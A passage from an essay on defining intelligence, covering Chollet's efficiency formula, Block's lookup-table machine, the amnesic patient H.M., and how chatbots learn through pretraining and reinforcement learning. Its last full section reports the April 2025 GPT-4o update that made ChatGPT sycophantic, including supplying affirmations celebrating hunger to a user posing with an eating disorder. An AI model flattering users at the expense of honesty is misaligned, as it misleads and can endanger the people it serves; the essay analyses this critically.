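Imagine two systems that reach the same skill at a new card game. The shortest program that plays at this level is 100 bits long, and each system had 20 bits of it built in. The first system had already played 10 related games, got 2 bits of relevant information from each, and retained all 20 bits. The second had played 1,000 related games and got an average of 0.2 bits from each, or 200 bits in total, but retained only 50. The total can exceed the length of the program because the formula counts information again if the system encounters it a second time without having retained it.

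Each round of the new game supplies another 2 bits. To reach the full 100 bits, the ten-game system needs 30 rounds (60 bits) and the thousand-game system needs 15 (30 bits). To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose GD is 0.5 for both and every other factor is 1, so the score is 0.5 / (P + E).

| What the tester counts | Ten-game system: P + E | Score | Thousand-game system: P + E | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
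| All experience, including the related games | 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 + 2.3 = 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Experience in the test, with earlier learning added to the priors | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Experience in the test, with earlier learning left out | 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 | 1.0 |

The ten-game system is well ahead if the tester counts all experience, including what came before the test. If the tester counts only practice in the new game, the thousand-game system is ahead because it needed half as much. Comparing two chatbots only by how many attempts they need at an unfamiliar puzzle also leaves out their earlier training, as in the bottom row.

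Chollet's formula partly guards against this mistake. If the measurement starts with the test, anything the system learned earlier is part of its initial state and counts as priors. The two systems then tie, as the middle row shows. The calculation no longer includes the 150 bits that the thousand-game system encountered but didn't retain. In practice, that system's head start would probably also lower its GD, which would put the ten-game system ahead again.

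### Measuring priors and experience

The example works only because it assumes the number of bits. Nobody knows the shortest program that plays a real game such as chess well. Chollet concedes that fully quantifying a system's priors is impractical. He instead proposes comparing systems with similar priors, controlling how much experience they get and stating which priors a test assumes.

These precautions are hard to apply to a language model trained on much of the internet. A tester would have to find everything in the training text relevant to the new game, including the rules of similar games, players' discussions and computer code, and then work out how much of the solution each passage supplied. Outsiders usually cannot inspect that text. Test designers can invent new tasks and keep them secret, which rules out direct practice, but a secret task may still resemble thousands of published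 ones. One weakness Chollet listed in his first ARC test was that it did not quantify generalisation difficulty.

Even with complete records, the tester would have to decide whether to treat pretraining (the stage in which the model learns to predict text) as priors or as experience. Evolution shaped the newborn's brain over a very long time, but Chollet counts only the resulting innate knowledge, not everything that happened to the child's ancestors. The middle row of the table is the right comparison if pretraining resembles evolution, and the top row is right if it resembles schooling. Pretraining seems closer to schooling when the task is something people invented, such as chess, because a large collection of internet text contains a great many chess games, while human evolution involved none. For more basic abilities, such as recognising objects, the comparison with evolution is more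 reasonable.

### Whose tasks count?

The definition also requires a choice about which tasks to include, and Chollet openly prefers tasks that suit humans. He built his own test on knowledge he considers innate in people, such as simple ideas of number and geometry and the understanding that objects persist and that some things act with goals. He did this for fairness, since comparing a person with a machine means little if one of them starts with far more relevant knowledge.

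But a system that starts with different knowledge will look like a slow learner on these tasks. Wang agrees with Chollet that tests should measure how well a system acquires skills, but he finds the ARC test too specific because it is entirely visual. He argues that a robot with sensors and limbs quite unlike a human's might be highly intelligent, and that testing it on human problems would be pointless. He would use varied tasks from many domains and treat each test as evidence that can never be conclusive.

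The scope and the weights ω therefore raise the same problem as the reference machine in universal intelligence, because a different choice can change the ranking. Their practical advantage is that an employer can judge whether a list of tasks resembles the work a system would have to do, which is almost impossible with a choice between two universal Turing machines. But a score based on human tasks supports a conclusion only about learning tasks of that kind.

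### Efficiency and final ability

Many people care more about what a system can do than about how quickly it learned. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, one speaker doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficiency in gaining skills, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it.

Chollet's formula does give credit for skill, since it multiplies by θ, which in one version is the best skill each system can reach. Suppose a fast learner reaches a skill of 0.5 at medical interpreting with priors and experience that add up to 1, while a slow learner reaches 0.9 with a total of 2. If GD is 0.5 for both, the fast learner scores 0.5 × 0.5 / 1 = 0.25 and the slow learner scores 0.9 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.225. A hospital would want the slow learner, even though it has the lower intelligence score.

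When the job is known, final ability is what matters. A hospital, for example, has no reason to care how much practice its interpreter needed. Efficiency matters more when nobody can predict the job, or when practice is scarce or expensive, as when a team responding to a new disease has only a few cases to learn from. Even then, efficiency isn't enough, because a fast learner may stop improving before it becomes useful.

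The difference is clearest in the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that ARC Prize uses, a system that can match "the learning efficiency of humans". A system that outperformed human experts in every profession but needed ten times as much practice would not meet this definition.

### Two reformulations from 2026

Chollet wanted to discount the help that developers give a system. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, May 2026) makes the absence of one kind of help its main requirement. Under its definition, a system has artificial adaptive intelligence to the extent that it performs competitively across a diverse range of tasks without people having to set any tunable *hyperparameters*. A hyperparameter is a setting that a person chooses and the system does not work out from data, such as the number of layers in a network or the size of each adjustment to its weights.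 Kriuk estimates that a typical applied project involves at least fifty such choices and sometimes several hundred.

Kriuk grants that larger models handle many more tasks, but argues that people still choose the prompts, the settings for further training and the documents a model can look up, so the human "has been moved, not removed". Large models also cannot change their own structure. A transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, does not turn into a decision tree when one would solve the problem better. Kriuk does not claim that any system without hyperparameters exists yet, and proposes the definition as a direction for research.

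This definition is appealing because people can count settings, unlike the bits in Chollet's formula. But the count may not reflect how much developers influence a system, since one choice, such as the type of network, can matter more than twenty minor settings. Developers could also fix every setting permanently, which would leave nothing to tune but would not remove their influence. Requiring the system to perform well on diverse tasks makes this harder to exploit but does not rule it out. The definition also sets no limit on experience, so the thousand-game system could satisfy it as easily as the ten-game system. It therefore captures only part of what Chollet meant by efficiency.

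In *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, Djordjevic (2026) defines *useful structure* as the information in a system's internal state that helps it predict or control whatever matters to its goal. *Acquisition efficiency* is the useful structure a system gains divided by the energy it dissipates while learning. *Adaptive reach* is the system's average success rate across a chosen set of environments. Djordjevic does not combine these quantities into one score.

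In a small example, an agent observes two bits, one that determines the correct action and one that is irrelevant. A rule learner stores only the relevant bit, a memoriser stores every combination of the two, and a third agent stores only the irrelevant bit. After eight rounds of training, the third agent is right half the time and the other two are always right, so training accuracy alone does not distinguish the rule learner from the memoriser. The rule learner and the third agent each use 16 units of energy and the memoriser uses 24, where one unit is the theoretical minimum for erasing one bit. The rule learner and the memoriser each gain one bit of useful structure, so their efficiencies are 1/16 and 1/24. The third agent gains none, so its efficiency is zero. In new environments with varying numbers of irrelevant bits, the rule learner's reach is 1.00, the memoriser's is 0.54 and the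 third agent's is 0.

The energy figures are based on assumptions about how many bits each design erases, not on measurements of a machine, so the example illustrates the definition without testing it. The example also depends on knowing exactly which bit matters. Djordjevic acknowledges that estimating useful structure in general is an unsolved problem. It would be particularly hard for a chatbot, because people use chatbots for many different goals.

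A trained model that has stopped learning gains no new structure, so its current acquisition efficiency is zero. Djordjevic keeps efficiency separate from reach and does not conclude that the model's intelligence is zero, because it may still succeed in a wide range of environments. Wang, by contrast, considers an ability that never changes to be the opposite of intelligence, however wide its range.

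## Does the definition let in too much or leave out too much?

Carnap's criterion of similarity suggests testing the plain definition of intelligence as learning and adapting on cases where ordinary judgement is firm. Most people would not call a spam filter intelligent, yet it can meet the definition by learning from data and adapting to new spam. They also would not call a man unintelligent for losing his memory if he could still reason well and get a joke, but the definition could exclude him because he may struggle to learn.

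### Learning and adapting without intelligence

An ordinary thermostat turns the heating on when a room gets too cold and off when it warms up. In a loose sense it adapts to its environment, but it always follows the same rule. It doesn't learn, so the definition excludes it. Some newer thermostats record when a household turns the heating up and use those records to set a schedule. These learn from data, so they meet the definition.

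A spam filter also meets the definition. A common kind counts how often each word appears in messages that the user has marked as spam, and how often it appears in the rest. If "prize" appears in 40 of every 100 spam messages and in 1 of every 100 others, the filter treats it as strong evidence of spam. When spammers switch to "reward", the user marks a few of the new messages, the counts change, and the filter begins to catch them. It has learned from data and adapted to a change in its environment. The definition doesn't require a range of abilities, so the filter qualifies even though it does only one thing.

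Whether the immune system fits the definition depends on what counts as learning. When a virus infects someone for the first time, the few immune cells that happen to recognise it multiply, and some of their descendants survive as memory cells. If the virus returns, the response is faster and stronger. Dearborn's phrase "profit by experience" describes this well. Someone could exclude the immune system by insisting that only minds learn, but then the definition would depend on an account of what a mind is.

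Colvin recognised that "adapt" alone is too broad because it covers instinct. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, add that even skin adapts to sunlight by tanning, and conclude that adaptation should not define intelligence at all.

Whether the definition covers natural selection depends on who or what has to do the learning. An antibiotic kills most of the bacteria in a population, the resistant ones reproduce, and soon the whole population is resistant, although no single bacterium has learned anything. A definition that refers to a person or an individual excludes this process, while one that refers to a "system" may include it. Wang excludes evolution by requiring adaptation within one system's lifetime. But that condition would not exclude programs that engineers write to solve problems by a similar process. Such a program generates many candidate designs, keeps the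 best, varies them and repeats, so it is a single system that changes within its own lifetime.

### A program that has stopped learning

A program might learn to diagnose eye disease from a million scans, after which its developers stop the training and hospitals use it unchanged. Whether the definition covers this program depends on the tense of "learn". Colvin's wording, "has learned, or can learn", includes it, but the present tense, "learns", excludes it. Wang's view that a program with fixed skills has no intelligence also excludes it.

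If the definition excludes a diagnostic program that stops learning after training, then, oddly, the program would lose its intelligence when a hospital starts using it, even though it would give the same diagnoses by the same method as on the last day of training. But many people would say that a program with a single skill was never intelligent, so this example doesn't settle whether an intelligent system must still be learning. A better test is a person who had ordinary human abilities and then lost much of the ability to learn.

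### The patient H.M.

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville operated on a 27-year-old man with severe epilepsy, whom researchers called H.M. Scoville removed tissue from the inner side of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. Afterwards H.M. could not form lasting memories of most facts and events. Scoville and Milner (1957), in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*, report that H.M. did the same jigsaw puzzles day after day without improving, and reread the same magazines without finding them familiar. Half an hour after lunch with Milner, he did not remember having eaten.

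His IQ did not fall after the operation. It was 104 shortly before, 112 in 1955 and 118 in 1962. His memory quotient, for which 100 is also average, was 67 in 1955 and 64 in 1962. Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968), in *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome*, suggest that his IQ rose because he was having fewer small seizures. He had up to twelve in one two-hour test session before the operation. His IQ was still 112 in his early seventies, according to *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I*.

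D.C., a doctor, had the same memory loss as H.M. after a similar operation, with an IQ of 122 and a memory quotient of 70. A third patient with severe memory loss had an IQ of only 78, but she also had a psychotic illness. Most of the psychotic patients had been too disturbed before surgery for detailed testing, so her score is poor evidence that the operation lowered her intelligence.

Whether H.M., who had amnesia, could still learn depends on how long learning has to last. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number and has to work out the rule from the examiner's responses, and the examiner changes the rule without saying so. In 1962 H.M. adapted to each change and completed all six stages without difficulty, but at the end he thought he had used the same rule throughout. He also made unusually few errors of sticking to an old rule. Milner and her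 colleagues think his amnesia probably helped, because he quickly forgot a rule once it had stopped working.

Some of H.M.'s learning lasted. Over three days he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although he did not remember having done it before. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* adds that he received spoken instructions each time, so his performance depended on knowledge as well as skill. He could draw an accurate floor plan of the bungalow he had moved into after the operation, and he knew that President Kennedy had been assassinated. *Evidence for semantic learning in profound amnesia* (O'Kane, Kensinger and Corkin, 2004) also reports signs that he had learned new facts. He had lost most of one kind of learning, but he is not an example of a person who could not learn at all.

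A defender of the definition could reply that H.M. did lose intelligence and that IQ tests missed the loss. The case of another patient, K.M., gives this reply some support. His IQ rose from 83 to 94 after surgery on both frontal lobes, as *Hebb and Cattell* recounts. Donald Hebb and Wilder Penfield concluded that the intelligence tests of the time could not reveal the effects of such damage, and suggested looking instead at how patients learn in social situations or adapt to drastic changes in their environment.

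Milner and colleagues compared the two men. In the card-sorting test, K.M. kept using old rules after they had stopped working. In a memory test, he made only one mistake when picking out 12 faces he had seen 90 seconds earlier. H.M. could adapt but did badly on the memory test. Brain damage can therefore impair either learning or adapting and largely spare the other, though the plain definition joins them with "and" as if they went together.

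H.M.'s daily life also suggests that his IQ score missed something. He depended on his mother's care, and after six months in a sheltered job mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard, he could not describe the work. He had lost much of his ability to adapt to everyday life, but that ability is only part of what people mean by intelligence. It would be strange to say that he had no intelligence while he was solving unfamiliar problems better than the average person. A person can therefore be intelligent at a given moment without being able to form lasting memories of facts and events, even though H.M. had needed that ability earlier to acquire the knowledge he was using. A similar question arises about a chatbot whose weights are frozen.

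### Intelligence as success with novel goals

Gignac and Szodorai define human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" using perceptual and cognitive processes, a definition that H.M. satisfies easily. "Maximal" refers to the best a person can do, since people often don't use their full ability. "Novel" means the person has not met the problem or practised similar ones before.

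Gignac and Szodorai's definition of intelligence doesn't mention learning. They regard learning as only one of many abilities that make up intelligence, and a minor one in the leading psychological model. One of their examples is a test in which a person sees two lines for an instant and says which is longer. The typical adult needs to see them for about 45 milliseconds. The task requires almost no knowledge or learning, yet people who need less time tend to do better on more complex mental tests, with a correlation of about 0.5. This is good evidence that intelligence tests measure more than learning, but it doesn't show that the ability to learn is unimportant. Gignac and Szodorai say that test batteries measure learning only in a limited way, partly because a psychologist has at most about 90 minutes to give the tests.

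They distinguish intelligence from three things that people often confuse with it:

- *Achievement* is what someone has gained in a particular area through teaching or practice. A law graduate who passes the bar exam has studied for it, so the questions are not novel in the required sense.
- *Expertise* is exceptionally high performance after extensive practice. Most adults can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. Two students raised this to 68 and 82 digits with about 250 hours of practice, but other research found that training on digits did not even improve memory for letters.
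- *Adaptation* is a good fit with the environment, which may come from instinct or from the body, as with tanned skin.

Gignac and Szodorai, like Chollet, warn that training can inflate an AI system's score, and they cite evidence of a similar effect in people. When people took a well-known 36-question reasoning test three times, they answered about two more questions correctly each time. Later studies suggested that these gains came from familiarity with the format and better strategy, not from better reasoning.

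Gignac and Szodorai concluded in April 2024 that the evidence supported "artificial achievement and expertise" more than artificial intelligence. They were judging the systems and tests of that time, and some of their examples were much older or narrower than the chatbots of 2024, such as a 2004 program for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle whose programmers had supplied much of the strategy. Their argument is also limited because a high score on a test that a system has practised for leaves open whether the system can handle novel problems. Settling that requires tests with new problems, and the results for one generation of systems may not hold for the next.

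### Block's lookup-table machine

What is new to a system depends on its history, which an observer may not know. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, uses an extreme example to show how misleading behaviour can be without that knowledge. The paper argues against the idea that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to anything someone types to it.

Block's machine holds a typed conversation that lasts up to an hour. Before anyone uses it, a large team of programmers lists every possible conversation of that length in which one side's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team might give the answers that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The machine then works as follows:

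1. The user types a sentence.
2. The machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with that sentence.
3. It picks one of them at random and types its second sentence.
4. The user replies, and the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences.

The process repeats until the hour is over. The machine never works anything out, and Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that his brilliant games are no evidence of his own brilliance.

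Nobody could build the full machine. Block supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. The list would then need 10^1500 entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. He argues that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is disputing a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence were just the capacity to respond sensibly, an unintelligent system with that capacity would be logically impossible.

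Requiring the machine to learn seems to exclude the machine, since its programmers fix the list in advance, but judged by its behaviour, it can learn. If a user says that her name is Ruth and half an hour later asks what her name is, the machine will answer "Ruth", because the list includes conversations in which the user has given that name. To do this it must also keep a record of the conversation, so something inside it changes.

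A longer list could imitate learning over a longer period. Block argues that an intelligent being's senses could pass on only a finite number of different signals in a finite time, so programmers could in principle list a response to every possible history. A robot's list could include everything a student would do during a year of learning French, from early mistakes to fluent conversation. No test of behaviour during that year could distinguish the robot from the student.

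A learning requirement therefore excludes Block's machine only if "learning" means a particular kind of process inside the system. Defining learning this way accepts Block's main conclusion, that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disagrees, arguing that the machine lacks intelligence because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. A definition based on this reply would have to identify a fault in the behaviour of a machine whose answers are all sensible.

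### What each repair costs

Requiring *novelty* deals well with exam preparation, and it excludes Block's machine, because its programmers have prepared it for every conversation. But a tester has to know the system's history and decide how different a problem must be to count as new. A spam filter, for example, receives new messages every day, but its goal never changes. The immune system regularly defeats viruses it has never encountered, so it would count as intelligent if novelty were the only requirement. Gignac and Szodorai can exclude it because their definition also requires perceptual and cognitive processes. For AI, however, they replace these with "computational algorithms", which every program uses, so this part of the definition excludes no program. It also makes the definition slightly different for people and machines. Chen wants to avoid this, so that "more intelligent" means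 the same thing when comparing two people as when comparing two AI systems.

*Breadth*, which Legg and Hutter require, excludes the spam filter, the learning thermostat and the immune system. But someone has to decide how much breadth is enough, and a strict threshold would exclude Crosby and Shevlin's composer, who is brilliant at music and helpless at everything else. Requiring breadth does not exclude Block's machine, which can talk about any subject. It also builds part of the conclusion into the definition. If "intelligent" means competent across a wide range of tasks, showing that a chatbot is intelligent takes much of the same evidence as showing that it is generally intelligent.

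A limit on *resources* addresses the absurd size of Block's list. If every extra step in a task multiplies the possibilities by ten, three extra steps multiply them by a thousand, and a system that checks them all soon runs out of time or memory. Block considers a definition that counts sensible behaviour as intelligent only if the system averts this explosion of possibilities, but he thinks it faces a dilemma. If the system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, a smaller version of his machine might count as intelligent in a short conversation in simple English. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, because human thinking may also only postpone it. Wang's version escapes the dilemma by requiring the system to cope when its knowledge and resources are insufficient. However, a tester must then know what knowledge and resources the system already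 has, and can't learn this from a good answer alone.

A condition on *internal processes* excludes Block's machine most directly. Block says the machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence needs. This richness may have to do with applying general principles of learning and problem solving, but he admits he can't say much more. Until someone can, the condition excludes his machine but doesn't settle whether most real systems are intelligent. The condition also makes a test score insufficient on its own, because testers would need evidence of how the system got its answers. People may also accept only processes like their own. Block tries to prevent this by ruling out certain kinds of process without requiring any particular kind. He would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from human ones.

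The remaining option is to accept all the awkward cases and treat intelligence as a matter of degree. Carson Johnston, in Western University's *Is Generative Artificial Intelligence Intelligent?*, tries out a definition based on how many functions a system can perform flexibly and adaptively through interaction with its environment. A system with only one such function then has a little intelligence, and people have a great deal. This removes the need for a strict boundary and fits the spam filter fairly well. But it isn't obvious how to rank H.M. and K.M. on a single scale, since they had lost different abilities. Johnston also concedes that the definition may be too undemanding to be useful in its present form. If even a spam filter has some intelligence, we learn very little about a chatbot by showing that it has some. It is more useful to ask how much it has, but as with Chollet's formula,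 the answer depends on which tasks are chosen and how they are weighted.

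## In what sense does a chatbot learn from data and feedback during training?

Developers train a chatbot in several stages. Pretraining makes a language model good at predicting text. Later stages make it imitate example answers, give answers that people prefer, and solve problems that a program can check. Every stage is learning in the engineer's sense, because a computer adjusts the model's weights. But "adapts to its environment" describes the stages in which the model acts and gets a response much better than those in which it only receives data.

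InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is the standard early example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains how OpenAI built it from the language model GPT-3. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar sequence of training stages for a later model, GPT-4o, with rewards from more varied sources. The table shows how each stage fills in details the informal definitions leave open.

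| Stage | Data | What changes | Environment | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A very large collection of text | The language model's weights | Fixed text that does not respond | Giving the actual next piece of text a high probability |
| Imitation | Example answers | The language model's weights | Fixed examples that do not respond | Giving the example answer a high probability |
| Reward modelling | People's rankings of answers | The weights of a separate reward model | Fixed rankings that do not respond | Predicting which answer people prefer |
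| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Prompts and the model's own answers | The language model's weights | A prompt, then a score from the reward model | A high score without much drift from the earlier model |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Problems and the model's own attempts | The language model's weights | A program that checks each attempt | Passing the check |

### Predicting text and imitating answers

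In pretraining, the computer measures each prediction by its *loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that came next. A probability of 0.2 gives a loss of about 1.6, and 0.9 gives about 0.1. The computer adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss, which can produce abilities that nobody set as a goal. For example, a model that can add will predict the last line of a worked sum better than one that can't.

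A model that predicts text well may still be a poor assistant. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more requests for stories. A web page could plausibly continue that way, since such a request might come from a list of writing exercises, but the reply is useless to the person who asked.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, to write example answers. The researchers trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. The model learned by predicting text, as in pretraining, but the text was now a good answer to a request.

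Even at this stage, a developer who judged the training only by how well the model predicted example answers would have stopped too early. After one pass through the examples, the model began to get worse at predicting example answers it had not seen. But further passes still improved people's ratings of the model's own answers, so the researchers made 16 passes.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

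Writing a good answer takes longer than recognising one. In the next stage, labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a second model, the *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward.

The Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians developed for paired comparisons, connects rewards to preferences. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

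P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, and it is 0.5 when they are equal. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the person's actual choice.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a weak business plan. Answer A points out that the plan has no obvious customers, and answer B praises it. The reward model gives A a reward of 1.5 and B a reward of 0.5, so the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a labeler will prefer A. If the labeler chooses A, the loss is 0.31, and the adjustment slightly widens the gap between the rewards. If the labeler chooses B, the loss is 1.31, and the adjustment, which now narrows the gap, is almost three times as strong.

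If labelers choose B in 70% of such comparisons, the rewards that best fit their choices put B ahead by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The reward model has then learned accurately from its data that people like praise for their business plans, but that isn't evidence of whether the plans are good.

Any two of the labelers who supplied the training data agreed about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on some labelers' choices predicted those labelers' choices 72.4% of the time and other labelers' choices 69.6% of the time, so the models had mostly learned preferences that the labelers shared. But these were the preferences of a small group, mainly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who followed OpenAI's instructions and did not see how anyone used the answers.

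### Adjusting the model to the reward

The next stage is *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error to get more reward. The language model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. When the reward comes from human preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

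In this stage, InstructGPT's environment presented a prompt, received one answer, returned one reward and ended the episode. Researchers call this a *bandit* environment, after the "one-armed bandit" or slot machine, because each pull of the lever is a separate gamble. InstructGPT's answers did not affect later prompts, whereas the agents in Legg and Hutter's formula have a whole history of actions and observations to learn from.

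The reward model is only an approximation of what labelers want, and it may give high rewards to strange answers unlike any that they ranked. To limit this problem, the researchers subtracted a penalty for moving away from the earlier model, the one trained on example answers. Leaving out a further term, the quantity to maximise is the average of

r − β × ln(p / p₀),

where r is the answer's reward, p is the probability that the current model gives to the answer, p₀ is the probability that the earlier model gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The further term rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text. Ouyang and colleagues added it because reinforcement learning had made the model worse at some standard language tests.

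In the business-plan example, suppose the earlier model gave only two answers, the critical one and the flattering one, with equal probability. The best trade-off multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e^(0.85/β). If β is 1, the model flatters 70% of the time, as often as labelers chose flattery. If β is 0.2, it flatters almost 99% of the time. Reinforcement learning can therefore turn a moderate preference among labelers into something the model does almost every time.

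Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. InstructGPT also followed instructions in other languages, although more than 96% of the later training data was in English. The researchers did not measure this ability systematically, and the model sometimes replied in English. Still, the ability suggests that the model had learned something more general than a set of good answers to particular requests.

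InstructGPT also picked up habits from the way people rated its answers. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows.

### Rewards from a program that checks answers

Developers don't need people to judge an answer when a program can check it. In mathematics, the program may compare a final answer with the known solution or check every step of a formal proof. In programming, it can run the model's code. The model makes many attempts, and the training algorithm makes the successful ones more likely.

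*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) gives the example of Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated about 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. The checker accepts or rejects a proof whether or not anyone likes it, so this reward is much closer to Thorndike's standard of "truth or fact" than a labeler's preference is. In other subjects the check may be less complete. For example, a program can pass all its developers' tests and still fail on an input they did not think of.

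Training InstructGPT on human feedback took far less computation than pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report 3,640 petaflop/s-days for pretraining GPT-3 and 60 for the reinforcement learning, where one petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day. A 2023 post on the blog Windows on Theory estimated that pretraining took over 99.9% of the computation used to train the general-purpose models of the time, and concluded that almost all of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining. The post compares the pretrained model to a forklift, which supplies strength, and the later training to the driver who directs it.

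In InstructGPT's figures, pretraining's share is about 98%, so 99.9% was too high as a general rule even then. According to the post, later training was small partly because it needed specially collected data, often with human labels. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks does not have this limit, because the model produces its own attempts and a program marks them. Silver and Sutton expect this kind of experience to become the main source of improvement. They also sketch how the share of the field's effort spent on reinforcement learning changes over time, but they give no measurements. The proportions from 2022 and 2023 are therefore a poor guide to the models of 2026.

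A training stage's share of computation also doesn't show how much the stage contributes. The small InstructGPT won its comparisons with GPT-3 after a tiny amount of extra training. A defender of the forklift view can reply that this training made the model more useful, not more intelligent, a distinction the Windows on Theory post itself makes. That reply is fairly convincing for InstructGPT, which mainly learned to do what people asked, but less so for AlphaProof, which learned to prove theorems it could not prove before.

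### Does the model adapt, or does the training process adapt it?

During training, a separate program calculates how to change each weight. Engineers choose the data and the reward, and decide when to stop. Someone could therefore argue that the model does not adapt, just as a key does not learn to fit a lock while a locksmith files it.

But people do not control the biological mechanisms that change the connections in their brains either, and we still say that they learn. The more important difference is that a person's brain contains its own means of learning, while the program that adjusts a chatbot's weights stays with the developer. "The chatbot learns" is a fair description of the model and the training program together, but the developer may release only the model.

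In pretraining, the text is the same whatever the model predicts, but in reinforcement learning the model's own answers become the data, so its present behaviour affects what it learns next. For example, if a model never tries a certain method of proof, the checker can't reward it for using that method. Reinforcement learning is much closer than pretraining to what Dearborn meant by profiting from experience.

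Wang's definition counts only adaptation within one system's lifetime, so it matters whether training resembles evolution or learning during a lifetime. The mechanism of training looks more like lifetime learning, because it changes one system step by step, while natural selection changes a population. Training also supplies facts, such as the capital of France, that people learn rather than inherit.

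In other ways training looks more like evolution. It happens before the system starts work, and it uses far more data than any person could take in. The developer can then release many identical copies of the trained system. A commenter on the blog Infinite Faculty who studies human vision rejects this comparison. The commenter notes that many neural networks train on orders of magnitude more data than people do, and thinks researchers should build more innate structure into them instead of treating pretraining as a substitute for evolution.

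Under Wang's definition, whether training counts as adaptation depends on when a model's lifetime begins. Training is adaptation within a lifetime if that lifetime begins with the untrained weights, but if it begins at release, training is part of the model's origin and only later changes count. The amount of data doesn't determine the starting point, because evolution also drew on far more than one lifetime. Either choice is consistent with the technology, so anyone who uses the definition has to say which they mean.

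### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

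The update combined several changes, including ways to make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change looked beneficial to OpenAI on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main reward counts for 80% of the total and user approval for the rest, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.66. If the main reward counts for only 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.64, even though neither answer has changed and nobody has decided to reward flattery.

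OpenAI tested the update before release, and most of the results looked good. The model did well on prepared sets of questions, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

The trial with users was especially unlikely to reveal the problem, because one of its measures was the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that had helped cause it. If people reward flattery in training, they will probably also reward it in a trial. Detecting this kind of error requires a measure that does not depend on users' approval.

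OpenAI began the release on 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, 27 April, it had decided the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version of the model, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its longer account, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy before release, give more weight to expert testers' impressions and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

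OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effects of the different changes, so we don't know how much of the sycophancy came from the new reward. But if the explanation is broadly right, the model became worse because it adapted successfully to its reward. A definition that requires only adaptation would count this as a success, but Thorndike's standard would not.

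### Do human text and ratings count as experience?

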